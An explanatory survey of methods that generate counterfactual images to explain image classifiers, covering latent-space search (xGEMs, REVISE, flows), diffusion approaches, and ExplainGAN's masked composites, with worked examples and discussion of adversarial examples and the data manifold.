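# Generated counterfactual images as explanations of image classifiers

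## What a counterfactual image is

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "smiling" or "not smiling" for a face. A counterfactual image is a variant of that picture, made by a generative model (a program that produces realistic images), that the classifier labels differently. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and people can learn very little from reading them. Researchers therefore make counterfactual images to see what in a picture affects the classifier's label.

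*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example, using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. The method starts with a face in the "not smiling" class and generates a row of variants of it, shown with the classifier's output above each one. The output rises along the row until the face is classified as "smiling". The starting photograph is the query image, and a variant classified as "smiling" is a counterfactual image. Comparing the two shows what would have had to be different about this face for the classifier to label it "smiling". It is reassuring if only the mouth has changed, but if the hair and the apparent sex have changed as well, the classifier may depend on more than the smile.

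### What a heat map leaves out

A saliency map, unlike a counterfactual image, is a heat map that colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) reports that Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, mainly highlights the mouth area in CelebA faces. This shows the viewer which region matters, but not whether the classifier responds to bared teeth, raised corners of the lips or lipstick.

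Heat maps have even more trouble with absent objects. Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues point out in *ExplainGAN* (2018) that saliency maps cannot adequately describe a prediction that rests on an object missing from the picture. If a classifier labels a face "no glasses", there are no glasses to highlight. In medical images, a disease may alter large parts of a chest X-ray, and Singla and colleagues note that the heat map then highlights almost everything and is of little use to the physician. They also cite a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor the data.

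Heat maps have the advantage of describing the picture that the classifier received, without using a second network that has errors of its own. The main doubt about counterfactual images is whether the network that generates them distorts the explanation.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes explanations that answer "why" from those that answer "why not". For example, if Alice is not eligible for a loan, her income of $20,000 a year answers "why", while the fact that she would have been eligible at $35,000 answers "why not". A counterfactual image is an explanation of the second kind.

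### The optimisation problem

The query image is $x$, and a candidate counterfactual image is $x'$. The classifier score $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives, for image $x$, to the class that the explanation aims at, such as "smiling". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, it normally lies where $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The idea of a counterfactual explanation is older than its use on images. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand and contest automated decisions, with European data protection law in mind. Roughly, their definition says that the system returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had other values and everything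 else had stayed the same. *Explaining in Style* (2021) gives a version for images and adds that the difference between the two inputs must be easy to explain. A photograph of a dog does not explain why the classifier labelled a particular cat a cat, even if the classifier labels the photograph "dog", because nearly everything differs between the two pictures.

This is why the problem includes a distance. In the form that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use, apart from notation, it reads:

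$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new image is from the old one. It may be the summed difference over all pixels, or LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) describes LPIPS as widely adopted in this field. The set $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold, the small part of the space of all pixel arrays that contains realistic images.

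Wachter and colleagues had the problem without $\mathcal{M}$. They looked for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the score one would like to see. The first term penalises a candidate for missing that score, the second for straying from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. In practice one keeps the classifier's weights fixed, adjusts the input step by step with the same kind of optimiser that trains networks, and raises $\lambda$ until the score comes close enough to $y'$. Several random starting points may lead to several different counterfactuals, all of which one can show to the person concerned.

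The search can return inputs that could not exist. In the paper's own test, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance exam score and race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When the search looked for changes that would give a student an average prediction, it returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which no student could have. The repair was to run the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keep the closer result. This is easy with three columns of data, but nobody can write down the permitted combinations of pixel values.

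In any solution, with or without $\mathcal{M}$, the smallest change is not always the clearest. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". Faint, unrelated pixel changes would be enough to move it across, but a viewer learns more from a pronounced change to the mouth alone. Samangouei and colleagues similarly asked in 2018 that the change be localised but not minimal.

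A counterfactual image also supports only limited conclusions about the classifier. Amgoud and Cooper prove that counterfactual explanations come in five distinct types, using a framework that assumes each feature has finitely many values. Pixels technically qualify, though people don't read an explanation pixel by pixel. They find that nearly all existing explainers belong to a single family, whose explanations are sufficient and local. Each one identifies a change that is enough to alter the class of one particular input, but other changes might also have been enough. For discrimination, Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

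### Adversarial examples and the data manifold

For images, leaving out $\mathcal{M}$ has a much worse result than an odd value in one column. Solving the problem without $\mathcal{M}$ nearly always produces an adversarial example, which is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet classified differently. DeepFool, a standard attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, which Wachter and colleagues called "a counterfactual by a different name".

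Such changes can be so small because their effects add up across many pixel values. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size to which Singla and colleagues reduced their faces, consists of 49,152 numbers. Suppose that near the query image the classifier score is approximately a weighted sum of these numbers. Shifting each number by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score, then raises the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Because that sum has 49,152 terms, a shift too faint to see in any one pixel can change the score by a large amount. The shifted image will also usually be closer to the query image than an image with a real smile would be, because a smile visibly alters a whole patch of the face.

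An adversarial example correctly answers the formal question. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues concede in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) that it shows a modification that alters the prediction. But people cannot see the modification, so it cannot show them a bias in the classifier. Instead, it shows how the classifier behaves on inputs that no camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues (2017) suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for pictures until researchers could characterise that space better.

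*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the remedy with a two-dimensional example. The data points all lie on a parabola, and a straight line separates the two classes. An unrestricted search moves straight towards the line and may end up well off the parabola, where no data point could occur. A search restricted to the parabola follows the curve to where it crosses the line. It usually travels further, but it ends at a point that could have been data.

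No formula describes the corresponding "curve" of realistic faces or X-rays, so an explainer (the whole procedure that produces counterfactual images) replaces $\mathcal{M}$ with the set of images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The latent space is the space of all such codes. Some explainers search this space for a code whose image lies across the decision boundary, while others train a network to produce the altered image in one pass.

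Moving an image through a latent space looks quite different from an adversarial attack. When Liu and colleagues pushed a handwritten 9 towards the class "2" or "6" in this way, the digit visibly changed shape at every stage, sometimes turning into a 0 before it became the target.

They wrote that a generator of this kind "guarantees" meaningful images, a claim that now looks too strong. The manifold condition excludes changes that look like noise. However, Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's output also varies slightly and erratically along the data manifold, so a minimal change between two realistic images can still mislead by exploiting a quirk that is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. Most of the explainers they review have no mechanism to prevent this.

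### Four kinds of generative model

The explainers differ most visibly in the model they use as a stand-in for the manifold.

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. The encoder immediately gives every query image a starting point in the latent space. The weakness of variational autoencoders is that their images are blurry, which Singla and colleagues observed in the faces produced by xGEMs, an autoencoder-based method.

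A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. This produces crisper images, but a plain GAN has no encoder. An explainer that starts from a given photograph must therefore train an encoder alongside the GAN or find the matching latent code another way.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and repeating this step. In its original form, it works on arrays as large as the image and has no compact code. Explanation methods therefore either add some noise to the query image and steer its removal, or use a diffusion autoencoder, which gives the denoising network a compact code for the image's content, typically 512 numbers.

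A flow model is a reversible map between noise and images, so each image has one code from which it can be recovered. Older flows are built from exactly invertible layers. Newer ones learn a velocity at each point and carry noise to an image along a continuous path. Bender and colleagues count Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, an explainer built on an invertible model, among the methods that use a generator to stay on the data manifold.

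### Three meanings of "black box"

Nearly every paper in this field describes the classifier as a black box, but the phrase has quite different meanings. Wachter and colleagues mean that the person who receives the explanation need not understand the classifier's internals. They acknowledge, however, that computing the explanation is efficient because modern classifiers are differentiable.

Other authors mean that the explainer ignores the classifier's architecture but can still compute how the classifier score changes with each pixel, which is called gradient access. In practice, this requires a copy of the network that one can run and differentiate, which its owner may not provide. Singla and colleagues state that their method needs the classifier's output value and gradient. The search in Joshi and colleagues also follows a gradient that passes through the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues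 do not list the requirement, but their method implies it because they train their generator on a loss computed from the classifier's output.

In the strictest usage of "black-box", the explainer can only submit images to the classifier and receive scores. This is called query access, and it is what anyone using a commercial classifier through an online interface has. Sobieski and Biecek reserve "black-box" for this case and call methods that exploit the classifier's differentiability "white-box". By their standard, most methods labelled "black-box" would not qualify.

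| Method | Year | Generative model | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGEMs | 2018 | Variational autoencoder | Gradients |
| ExplainGAN | 2018 | GAN with an encoder for each class | Gradients (implied by its training loss) |
| Progressive exaggeration | 2019 | GAN with an encoder, conditioned on the desired score | Scores and gradients |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | 2024 | Diffusion autoencoder | Scores only |

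Query access makes the problem much harder. Estimating the gradient once by slightly changing each number in the image separately and requesting a new score each time would take about 49,000 queries for the 128 by 128 colour image above. Sobieski and Biecek instead work on the 512-number code. They train a small network to imitate the classifier score near one image, then take that network's gradient. In 2024 they reported better results than the previous best query-only method on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of CelebA faces, and results competitive with gradient-based methods. A year later, however, Bender and colleagues listed this method, TIME and DiffEx as explainers that don't use the classifier's gradients, and judged all three weaker on the usual metrics.

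## Searching a generator's latent space: xGEMs

The simplest way to use a generator as a stand-in for the data manifold is to move through its latent space until the classifier gives the generated image a different label. Joshi and colleagues published this method in 2018 and called the resulting images xGEMs, or manifold guided exemplars. Most later search methods keep the same approach but replace one part that fails on some images.

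### The search, step by step

The explainer uses three networks: the classifier, a generator $G$, and an encoder $E$ that finds an image's latent code. Joshi and colleagues train the generator and encoder beforehand, without labels. They use a variational autoencoder, although a GAN with an added encoder would also work. During the search, all three networks stay fixed and only the latent code $z$ changes.

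1. Encode the query image $x$ to get the starting code, $z = E(x)$.
2. Decode the current code into an image $G(z)$ and pass the image to the classifier.
3. Compute the total loss
$$J(z) = L(x, G(z)) + \lambda\, \ell(f(G(z)))$$
where $L$ is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the image departs from the query image, and $\ell$ is the classifier's own training loss with the target class as the correct answer. For most classifiers $\ell$ is $-\log f(G(z))$.
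4. Move the code a small step downhill, $z \leftarrow z - \eta \nabla J(z)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label switches to the target class. The last decoded image is the counterfactual image.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm has a plus sign, which would increase the loss and move the code away from the target class. The paper defines the solution as the code that minimises the total loss, so the plus must be a misprint. Liu and colleagues (2019) minimise a nearly identical objective by gradient descent, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) also writes latent search as a minimisation. That paper still uses REVISE, a version of the search that Joshi and others published in 2019.

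A second discrepancy is that the printed loop runs "while not converged", but in the text the search stops when the label switches. These two rules can give very different images.

### A worked example on a parabola

This example adapts the parabola figure in Joshi and colleagues, using simple numbers. The latent code is a single number $z$ and the generator is $G(z) = (z, z^2)$, so every "image" it can produce is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ on a parabola. The classifier uses only $x_2$, and its decision boundary is the line $x_2 = 1$. The query is $(2, 4)$, and the target class lies below the line.

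In the whole plane, the nearest point on the boundary is $(2, 1)$, straight down at distance 3. No code produces this point, because a point on the curve with $x_1 = 2$ must have $x_2 = 4$. The point $(2, 1)$ is the counterpart of an adversarial example. The curve meets the boundary at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The latent search crosses at the nearer of these, $(1, 1)$, which is at distance $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$.

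Along the way, $x_1$ has also fallen from 2 to 1. The classifier ignores $x_1$, but the generator has no code that lowers $x_2$ without changing $x_1$. Suppose $x_2$ measured how far the corners of a mouth rise and $x_1$ measured how far the cheeks lift. A viewer comparing the two pictures would see both features change and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier uses the cheeks.

The same example shows what $\lambda$ does. Let the classifier score be $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{x_2 - 1})$, which equals ½ on the boundary and rises as $x_2$ falls, and let $L$ be the squared distance. At the query, the slope of $L$ is zero, so the first step comes entirely from the classifier loss, whose slope is about 3.8. If $\eta\lambda = 0.05$, the code moves from 2 to 1.81 and the image moves to $(1.81, 3.27)$. With the misprinted plus sign, the image would move to $(2.19, 4.80)$, further from the boundary.

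As the code leaves its starting point, the reconstruction loss pulls it back more strongly, until the two slopes cancel and the search comes to rest:

| $\lambda$ | Where the search comes to rest | Classifier score for the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1.50, 2.24) | 0.22 |
| 14 | (1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 50 | (0.27, 0.07) | 0.72 |

With $\lambda$ below 14, the search stalls before it reaches the boundary and produces no counterfactual image. With a larger $\lambda$, the search overshoots the boundary if it runs to convergence. Stopping as soon as the label changes prevents the overshoot but doesn't help a search that stalls.

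The threshold of 14 is specific to this example. It depends on the scales of the two losses, so a value that suits one classifier and generator may not suit another. Joshi and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for the faces they show. Liu and colleagues suggest finding $\lambda$ by bisection, solving the problem again at each step. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, in *Clarity* (2024), chose it by looking at the results.

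*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken et al., 2024) examined the effect of $\lambda$ in REVISE, where it multiplies the distance term instead of the classifier loss. A larger $\lambda$ kept the images closer to the query image. However, a separately trained, simpler classifier was less likely to assign them the new label, and the search took longer than with no distance term. A tight constraint on distance seems to favour changes specific to one classifier, which is also the problem with adversarial examples.

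### What the path shows

The intermediate images in a search can be as informative as the final one. Joshi and colleagues examined such images using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier and an autoencoder that compresses each digit to 100 numbers. As the search moved a 5 towards the class "7", the classifier first relabelled it "8" and only later "7". The images labelled "8" already looked like a 7 to the researchers, who concluded that the classifier is biased towards "8" in this region. They also found that a slight smudge was enough to change the classifier's label from "1" to "8".

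These examples are individual digits that the authors chose, and the paper does not report how often the detour occurs. The route also depends on the generator, since another autoencoder might arrange its codes so that the path from 5 to 7 never comes near an 8.

With two classes, one can summarise a path by plotting the classifier score against the distance that the image has moved from its starting reconstruction. Joshi and colleagues call this plot a "confidence manifold" and fit a logistic curve to it:

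$$s(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(d - d_0)}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $k$ is how steeply the score changes and $d_0$ is the distance at which the score passes ½. They used the curves to compare two classifiers that distinguish black from blond hair, a ResNet (a widely used deep network) and a small four-layer network. They repeated the search for each face at several points during training.

The curves became steeper as training went on. When the two networks were about equally accurate, the small network's boundary was closer to the example faces than the ResNet's. The small network first labelled one blond face "black" with high confidence, but labelled it correctly later in training. Across about 4,000 faces, the ResNet's curves varied less in steepness than the small network's. Both networks had small values of $d_0$ for blond men, which the authors interpret as lower confidence about that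 group.

Accuracy alone would not have shown these differences. The comparison is reasonably fair because both networks are tested with the same generator and the same starting code. The distances mean little outside that generator and cannot be compared with those from a study that used a different one.

### Flat gradients and missing gradients

Gradient descent can stall when the gradient becomes too small. Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020) report this problem with a classifier of facial expressions in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*. In early trials, the gradient shrank from around $10^{-1}$ to around $10^{-8}$ in fewer than five steps. Even after they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, 45 of 1,000 searches got stuck before the classifier's confidence in the target class reached 95%.

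Their alternative is an evolutionary search, which requires only query access:

1. Draw 50 random latent codes, decode them and submit the images to the classifier.
2. Keep the ten codes whose class probabilities come closest to the desired ones.
3. Make two copies of each survivor and shift every copy by a random amount.
4. Score the enlarged population, keep the best ten again, and repeat until all ten are good enough.

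The evolutionary search uses momentum too. Each new shift is 30% the shift that produced the surviving code and 70% fresh noise. A code that survived selection probably moved in a useful direction, so continuing that way makes sense. Momentum cut the average number of classifier calls by 19%, from 323 to 263. Gradient descent needed 378 on average. Unlike gradient descent, the evolutionary search succeeded in all 1,000 runs, and it was about 31 times faster, partly because it can submit many codes to the classifier at once.

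The method works for classifiers that have no gradient, and it has been applied to a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that predicts people's income. But the search starts from random codes and has no query image, so its images are not counterfactual in the sense used here. It produces a face that the classifier confidently labels "surprised" without showing what would have to change in a particular face. Explaining a single image would require starting the population near that image's code and adding a penalty for distance.

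Searching without gradients is also slow when the latent code is long. Dombrowski and colleagues tested a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues that tries codes near the query's and runs the classifier on each resulting image. With a generator whose code has as many dimensions as the image, the median search took 15 minutes, and 438 of 500 searches succeeded.

Theobald and colleagues attribute the flat gradient to a shortage of training images that lie between two classes. Somewhere in that gap, the classifier's score jumps from near 0 to near 1, and it is flat on either side. A search that crosses the jump therefore stops early, on an image that may belong to neither class. Searching in latent space narrows the gap but doesn't remove the jump.

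They therefore train several classifiers directly on the latent codes, where the score changes more gradually, and follow the gradient of their average loss. Averaging reduces the noise in the gradient, and the search runs about ten times faster because it no longer decodes an image at every step. In the examples they print, their digits look more convincing than those from REVISE, even when REVISE also uses an ensemble of classifiers. They compare the images only by eye and report no measured scores.

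This repair has a serious drawback. The new classifiers take latent codes as input, so the method cannot explain an existing classifier that takes images. It is useful to someone who can choose an explainable classifier from the start, and on MNIST the accuracy was only slightly lower (98% instead of 99%).

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) avoids iterative search in a different way. The method first trains a linear model, with weights $w$, to imitate the classifier on latent codes. If $v_k$ is the direction in latent space that corresponds to one visual feature, it then computes the new code in a single step:

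$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^{T}z}{w^{T}v_k}\, v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^T$ gives $w^{T}z' = -w^{T}z$, so the new code is as far beyond the linear model's boundary as the old one was in front of it. The step doesn't rely on a gradient that could vanish, and there is no $\lambda$ to choose. It always changes the linear model's label, but it may not change the classifier's label where the linear model approximates the classifier poorly.

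### More than one explanation

A search from one starting code returns one counterfactual image, and the change is often obvious, such as adding a smile to make the classifier label a face "smiling". Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such results trivial because a developer learns nothing from them about the classifier's biases. Their method, DiVE, searches for several changes at once and tries to make them differ.

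DiVE starts with a variational autoencoder whose training encourages each latent number to control a separate visual feature. It then searches for $n$ shifts $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ of the query's code $z$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}}(\epsilon_i) + \lambda \sum_i \big( \lVert x - G(z + \epsilon_i) \rVert_1 + \gamma \lVert \epsilon_i \rVert_1 \big) + \alpha \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \cos^2(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)}$$

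The first term rewards reaching the desired classifier score, though its printed formula lacks a minus sign, an error similar to the misprint in xGEMs. The second keeps each image close to the query image and each shift sparse, meaning it changes few latent numbers. The third is smallest when the shifts are at right angles to one another.

Keeping the shifts at right angles to one another is not enough, because several latent numbers may affect the smile, and DiVE could return images that all change the smile in different ways. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the classifier's output responds to each latent number, using the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability. In one variant they sort the latent numbers by influence and divide them into groups, and in another they group the numbers that act jointly on the classifier. Each shift may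 change only the numbers in its own group, so at most a few of the shifts can change the smile.

An explanation counted as successful if the classifier changed its label while an oracle classifier, trained on a different and larger set of faces, still detected the original attribute. For a classifier of "young" faces, 19% of the images from an xGEMs search with an improved autoencoder succeeded. An autoencoder with better separated features raised this to 35%, and DiVE reached 44%. Sorting the latent numbers by influence barely changed the result (43%), but grouping those that act jointly raised it to 51%. The better autoencoder therefore contributed nearly as much as all of DiVE's additions to the search.

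An adversarial example would also pass this test, because it would change the classifier's label, leave the oracle's label unchanged and stay close to the query image. The test therefore relies on the autoencoder to exclude such images, and a high success rate alone does not show that the changes are meaningful to people. Rodríguez and colleagues found a significant correlation between the oracle's labels and those of human judges, which gives some reassurance about the oracle.

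DiVE's autoencoder can learn from different data than the classifier. In a test with synthetic letters, the autoencoder trained on one part of the alphabet and still helped expose a classifier's reliance on fonts in another part. DiVE is still in use. *XposedMIA* (2026) includes it among the explainers on which it tests attacks that infer whether a picture was in a classifier's training data.

### What the generator cannot draw

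The original xGEMs faces are blurry because of their autoencoder. Rodríguez and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. For a smile classifier, xGEMs scored 106.3 with its original autoencoder and 66.9 with the newer design. DiVE scored 55.9 when its autoencoder learned to match pixels, and 29.4 when it learned to match the features that a separate vision network extracts.

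These gains come largely from the generator. Dombrowski and colleagues chose not to report this measure for their own search, arguing that it would mostly repeat the generative model's score.

Loss of detail is harder to notice than blur, and potentially more misleading. An encoder that compresses a photograph to a few hundred numbers must discard something, and the search cannot alter a feature that those numbers do not record. If the classifier relies on a fine texture that the autoencoder smooths away, no counterfactual image will reveal that reliance. The classifier may even label the reconstruction of the query image differently from the original before the search begins. Joshi and colleagues sensibly print the reconstruction beside the original, since viewers should compare the counterfactual image with the reconstruction.

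Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, uses a flow, which can recover every image exactly from its code. It therefore needs no reconstruction loss, and no $\lambda$ to balance that loss against the classifier score. The search follows the gradient of the classifier score alone and stops when the score passes a threshold, typically 0.99.

The authors also prove why such a search stays near the data manifold. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the image changes with each latent number. If the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels is $\nabla f$, one small latent step changes the image by approximately

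$$\eta\, J J^{T} \nabla f$$

In the parabola example at $(2, 4)$, $J$ is the column $(1, 4)$. The classifier's gradient points along $(0, -1)$, and multiplying it by $JJ^{T}$ gives $(-4, -16)$, which points along the curve. This multiplication keeps the search on the curve, but it also changes $x_1$. For a flow, $J$ is square and steps off the manifold are possible in principle. But Dombrowski and colleagues show that, for a well-trained flow, the off-manifold part of the step shrinks to zero as the data concentrate around the manifold.

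They checked this on a helix in three-dimensional space, where the distance to the manifold is known exactly. Across 1,000 searches, the median distance from the end point to the helix was 2.34 when the search ran in the original space and 0.01 when it ran in the flow's latent space. On real images, the changes were easy to interpret. When the target class was "9", the search closed the gap at the top of a 4 but kept its slant and stroke width. When the target was "cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart, a healthy chest X-ray became brighter in the centre, so that the heart looked bigger.

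The difficulty with $x_1$ remains even when the generator is invertible. A flow trained on faces in which two features always occur together will tend to change them together. Theobald and colleagues found an ambiguous case of this kind, in which a REVISE search for a new hair colour also changed the apparent gender of some faces or added make-up. They counted these changes as distortion, whereas Joshi and colleagues had taken changes of gender as evidence that a hair-colour classifier was confounded.

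Flows also need a lot of memory because every layer must be as large as the image. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues instead used a GAN with an approximate encoding. The proof then requires stronger assumptions, and the images again lose detail. With a smaller GAN, the reconstruction of one portrait did not reproduce an arm, and backgrounds changed along with the hair.

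Recent work mostly looks for better latent spaces to search. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) searches the latent space of large pretrained image generators, which avoids training a new generator for each dataset. *CLEAR* (2026) steers a flow in latent space because steering a diffusion model at full image size is slow. *LeapFactual* (2025) applies a newer way of training flows to the same problem.

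## Training a network to redraw part of the image: ExplainGAN

A latent search starts from scratch for every query image and gives little control over which parts of the picture change. ExplainGAN, which Samangouei and colleagues presented in 2018, instead trains a network to turn a query image into a counterfactual image in a single pass. The network also produces a mask that marks which pixels differ between the two images.

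If $x$ is the query image, $t$ the altered image and $m$ the mask, the design aims at three conditions:

$$F(x) \neq F(t), \qquad x \odot m \neq t \odot m, \qquad x \odot (1-m) = t \odot (1-m)$$

Here $F$ is the class the classifier predicts, 0 or 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The classifier must label the two images differently, and the images must differ where the mask is 1 and match where it is 0.

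### From one code to three pictures

Before ExplainGAN is trained, the classifier is run on every training image. The images are then split into two groups, $S_0$ and $S_1$, by the classifier's predictions rather than their true labels. Suppose the classifier predicts "glasses" for faces with heavy eyebrows. Those faces go into the "glasses" group, so the network can learn that thickening the eyebrows is one way to change the prediction to "glasses". If the images were grouped by their true labels, the network would learn only what glasses look like.

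Each group has its own encoder, $E_0$ or $E_1$, although the two share their last few layers. The encoder compresses the image to a latent code $z$, and a decoder turns this one code into three pictures. For a face in the "no glasses" group, they are:

- $G_0(z)$, a reconstruction of the face as it was
- $G_1(z)$, the transformed image, in which the face has glasses
- $G_m(z)$, the mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

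The last step uses the mask to blend the transformed image into the original photograph. The result is the composite:

$$C_1(x) = x \odot (1 - G_m(z)) + G_1(z) \odot G_m(z)$$

For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the photograph and 0.2 in the transformed image, its brightness in the composite is 0.8 when the mask is 0, 0.2 when the mask is 1, and 0.5 when the mask is ½. For a face in the "glasses" group, the same formula applies with $G_0$ in place of $G_1$.

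In latent search, the autoencoder blurs the whole picture. The composite reduces this problem because it uses the photograph's own pixels outside the mask, so any loss of detail stays inside the region that changes.

### The training losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of a GAN loss, a classifier loss, a reconstruction loss and penalties on the mask, while the classifier stays fixed.

The GAN loss makes the images realistic. It uses one discriminator per class, and the one for class 1 learns to distinguish images that the classifier labels 1 from three kinds of generated image:

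$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN},1} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S_1}\big[\log D_1(x) + \log(1 - D_1(G_1(E_1(x))))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in S_0}\big[\log(1 - D_1(G_1(E_0(x)))) + \log(1 - D_1(C_1(x)))\big]$$

The generated images are, in order, reconstructions of class 1 images, transformed versions of class 0 images, and composites. The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity, while the encoders and decoder are trained to lower it. Without this loss, the decoder could change the label with an adversarial pattern inside the mask.

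The classifier loss pushes the composites across the decision boundary. With $f(x)$ as the classifier score for class 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S_0}\big[-\log f(C_1(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in S_1}\big[-\log(1 - f(C_0(x)))\big]$$

Without this loss, the classifier would influence training only through how it sorted the images. The paper's text describes the loss as covering both the generated images and the composites, but the formula includes only the composites.

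The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, $\lVert G_j(E_j(x)) - x \rVert^2$. It forces the code to record details such as pose and lighting. The transformed image comes from the same code, so it can resemble the query image. Without the reconstruction loss, the decoder would be less likely to draw the same person.

### Four penalties on the mask

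Many changes that satisfy these three losses would be hard to interpret. For example, if every pixel changes a little, a viewer cannot tell which changes mattered to the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues therefore add four penalties, called priors because they express in advance what a good explanation should look like. They did not test the priors one at a time, but the formulas show what each one prevents.

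In what follows, $n$ is the number of pixels and the query image belongs to class 0.

The consistency prior penalises differences between the query image and the transformed image outside the mask:

$$\lVert (1 - G_m(z)) \odot (x - G_1(z)) \rVert^2$$

The composite discards whatever the decoder draws outside the mask, so without this prior the transformed image could have a new background or hairstyle there. A viewer would then see changes that the mask does not mark.

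The count prior limits the size of the mask:

$$\max\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_m(z)_i,\; \kappa\Big)$$

A mask that equals 1 everywhere incurs no penalty from the other three priors, so without the prior on mask size, the network could redraw the entire picture. The constant $\kappa$ is the researchers' rough estimate of the share of pixels that should change. If $\kappa$ is 0.05, a mask covering 20% of the image incurs a penalty of 0.20, but masks covering 5% and 1% both incur a penalty of 0.05. Shrinking the mask below $\kappa$ doesn't lower the penalty, so this prior doesn't push the network toward changes too small to see.

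The smoothness prior adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, $|\nabla G_m(z)|$. A solid square of 100 masked pixels has 40 borders between masked and unmasked pixels, while 100 scattered pixels have 400. The count prior treats the two masks alike, so without the smoothness prior the changes could spread over the picture as specks.

The entropy prior pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 by penalising $\min(G_m(z), 1 - G_m(z))$ at each pixel. The count prior gives the same penalty to a mask that equals 1 on a fifth of the image and one that equals 0.2 everywhere, and the smoothness prior penalises the uniform mask less. The uniform mask would blend the transformed image faintly into the whole photograph.

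Other explainers also need a constraint to keep changes local. The generator in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) produces a difference image to add to the query image, and without a reconstruction loss it tended to alter the whole picture. Some diffusion methods also use masks. *MaskDiME* (2026), for example, uses the classifier's gradients to determine where the image may change.

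Because of these priors, the size and compactness of the change depend partly on the researchers' settings. Samangouei and colleagues used the same loss weights on all their datasets except for $\kappa$ and the weight of the smoothness prior, which they had to adjust. If a classifier relied on overall brightness, the priors would still push ExplainGAN towards a compact local change. The method in *Diffusion-based Iterative Counterfactual Explanations for Fetal Ultrasound Image Quality Assessment* (2024) is designed to allow more global changes, because its classifier judges whether a whole scan shows a standard view.

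### Glasses, moustaches and heart chambers

Samangouei and colleagues tested ExplainGAN on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CelebA faces and a new collection of 72,000 ultrasound images of the heart. They trained each classifier on only 2,000 images, but trained ExplainGAN on 50,000 digits, 50,000 items of clothing, 60,000 ultrasound images or 160,000 faces, depending on the dataset.

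On the faces shown in the paper, the masks closely followed the outline of the glasses or moustache, although nobody had given the network such outlines. One mask left out strands of hair that fell across a pair of glasses.

The ultrasound images are a harder test because most viewers don't know what to look for. The classifier distinguishes two views, both taken with the probe near the tip of the heart. Veitla and Bhasin (2022) explain in *Focused Cardiac Assessment in Kidney Care* that the apical four-chamber view shows both ventricles and both atria. Rotating the probe by 90 degrees gives the apical two-chamber view, which ideally shows only the left ventricle and left atrium. The right ventricle and right atrium should therefore appear only in the four-chamber view.

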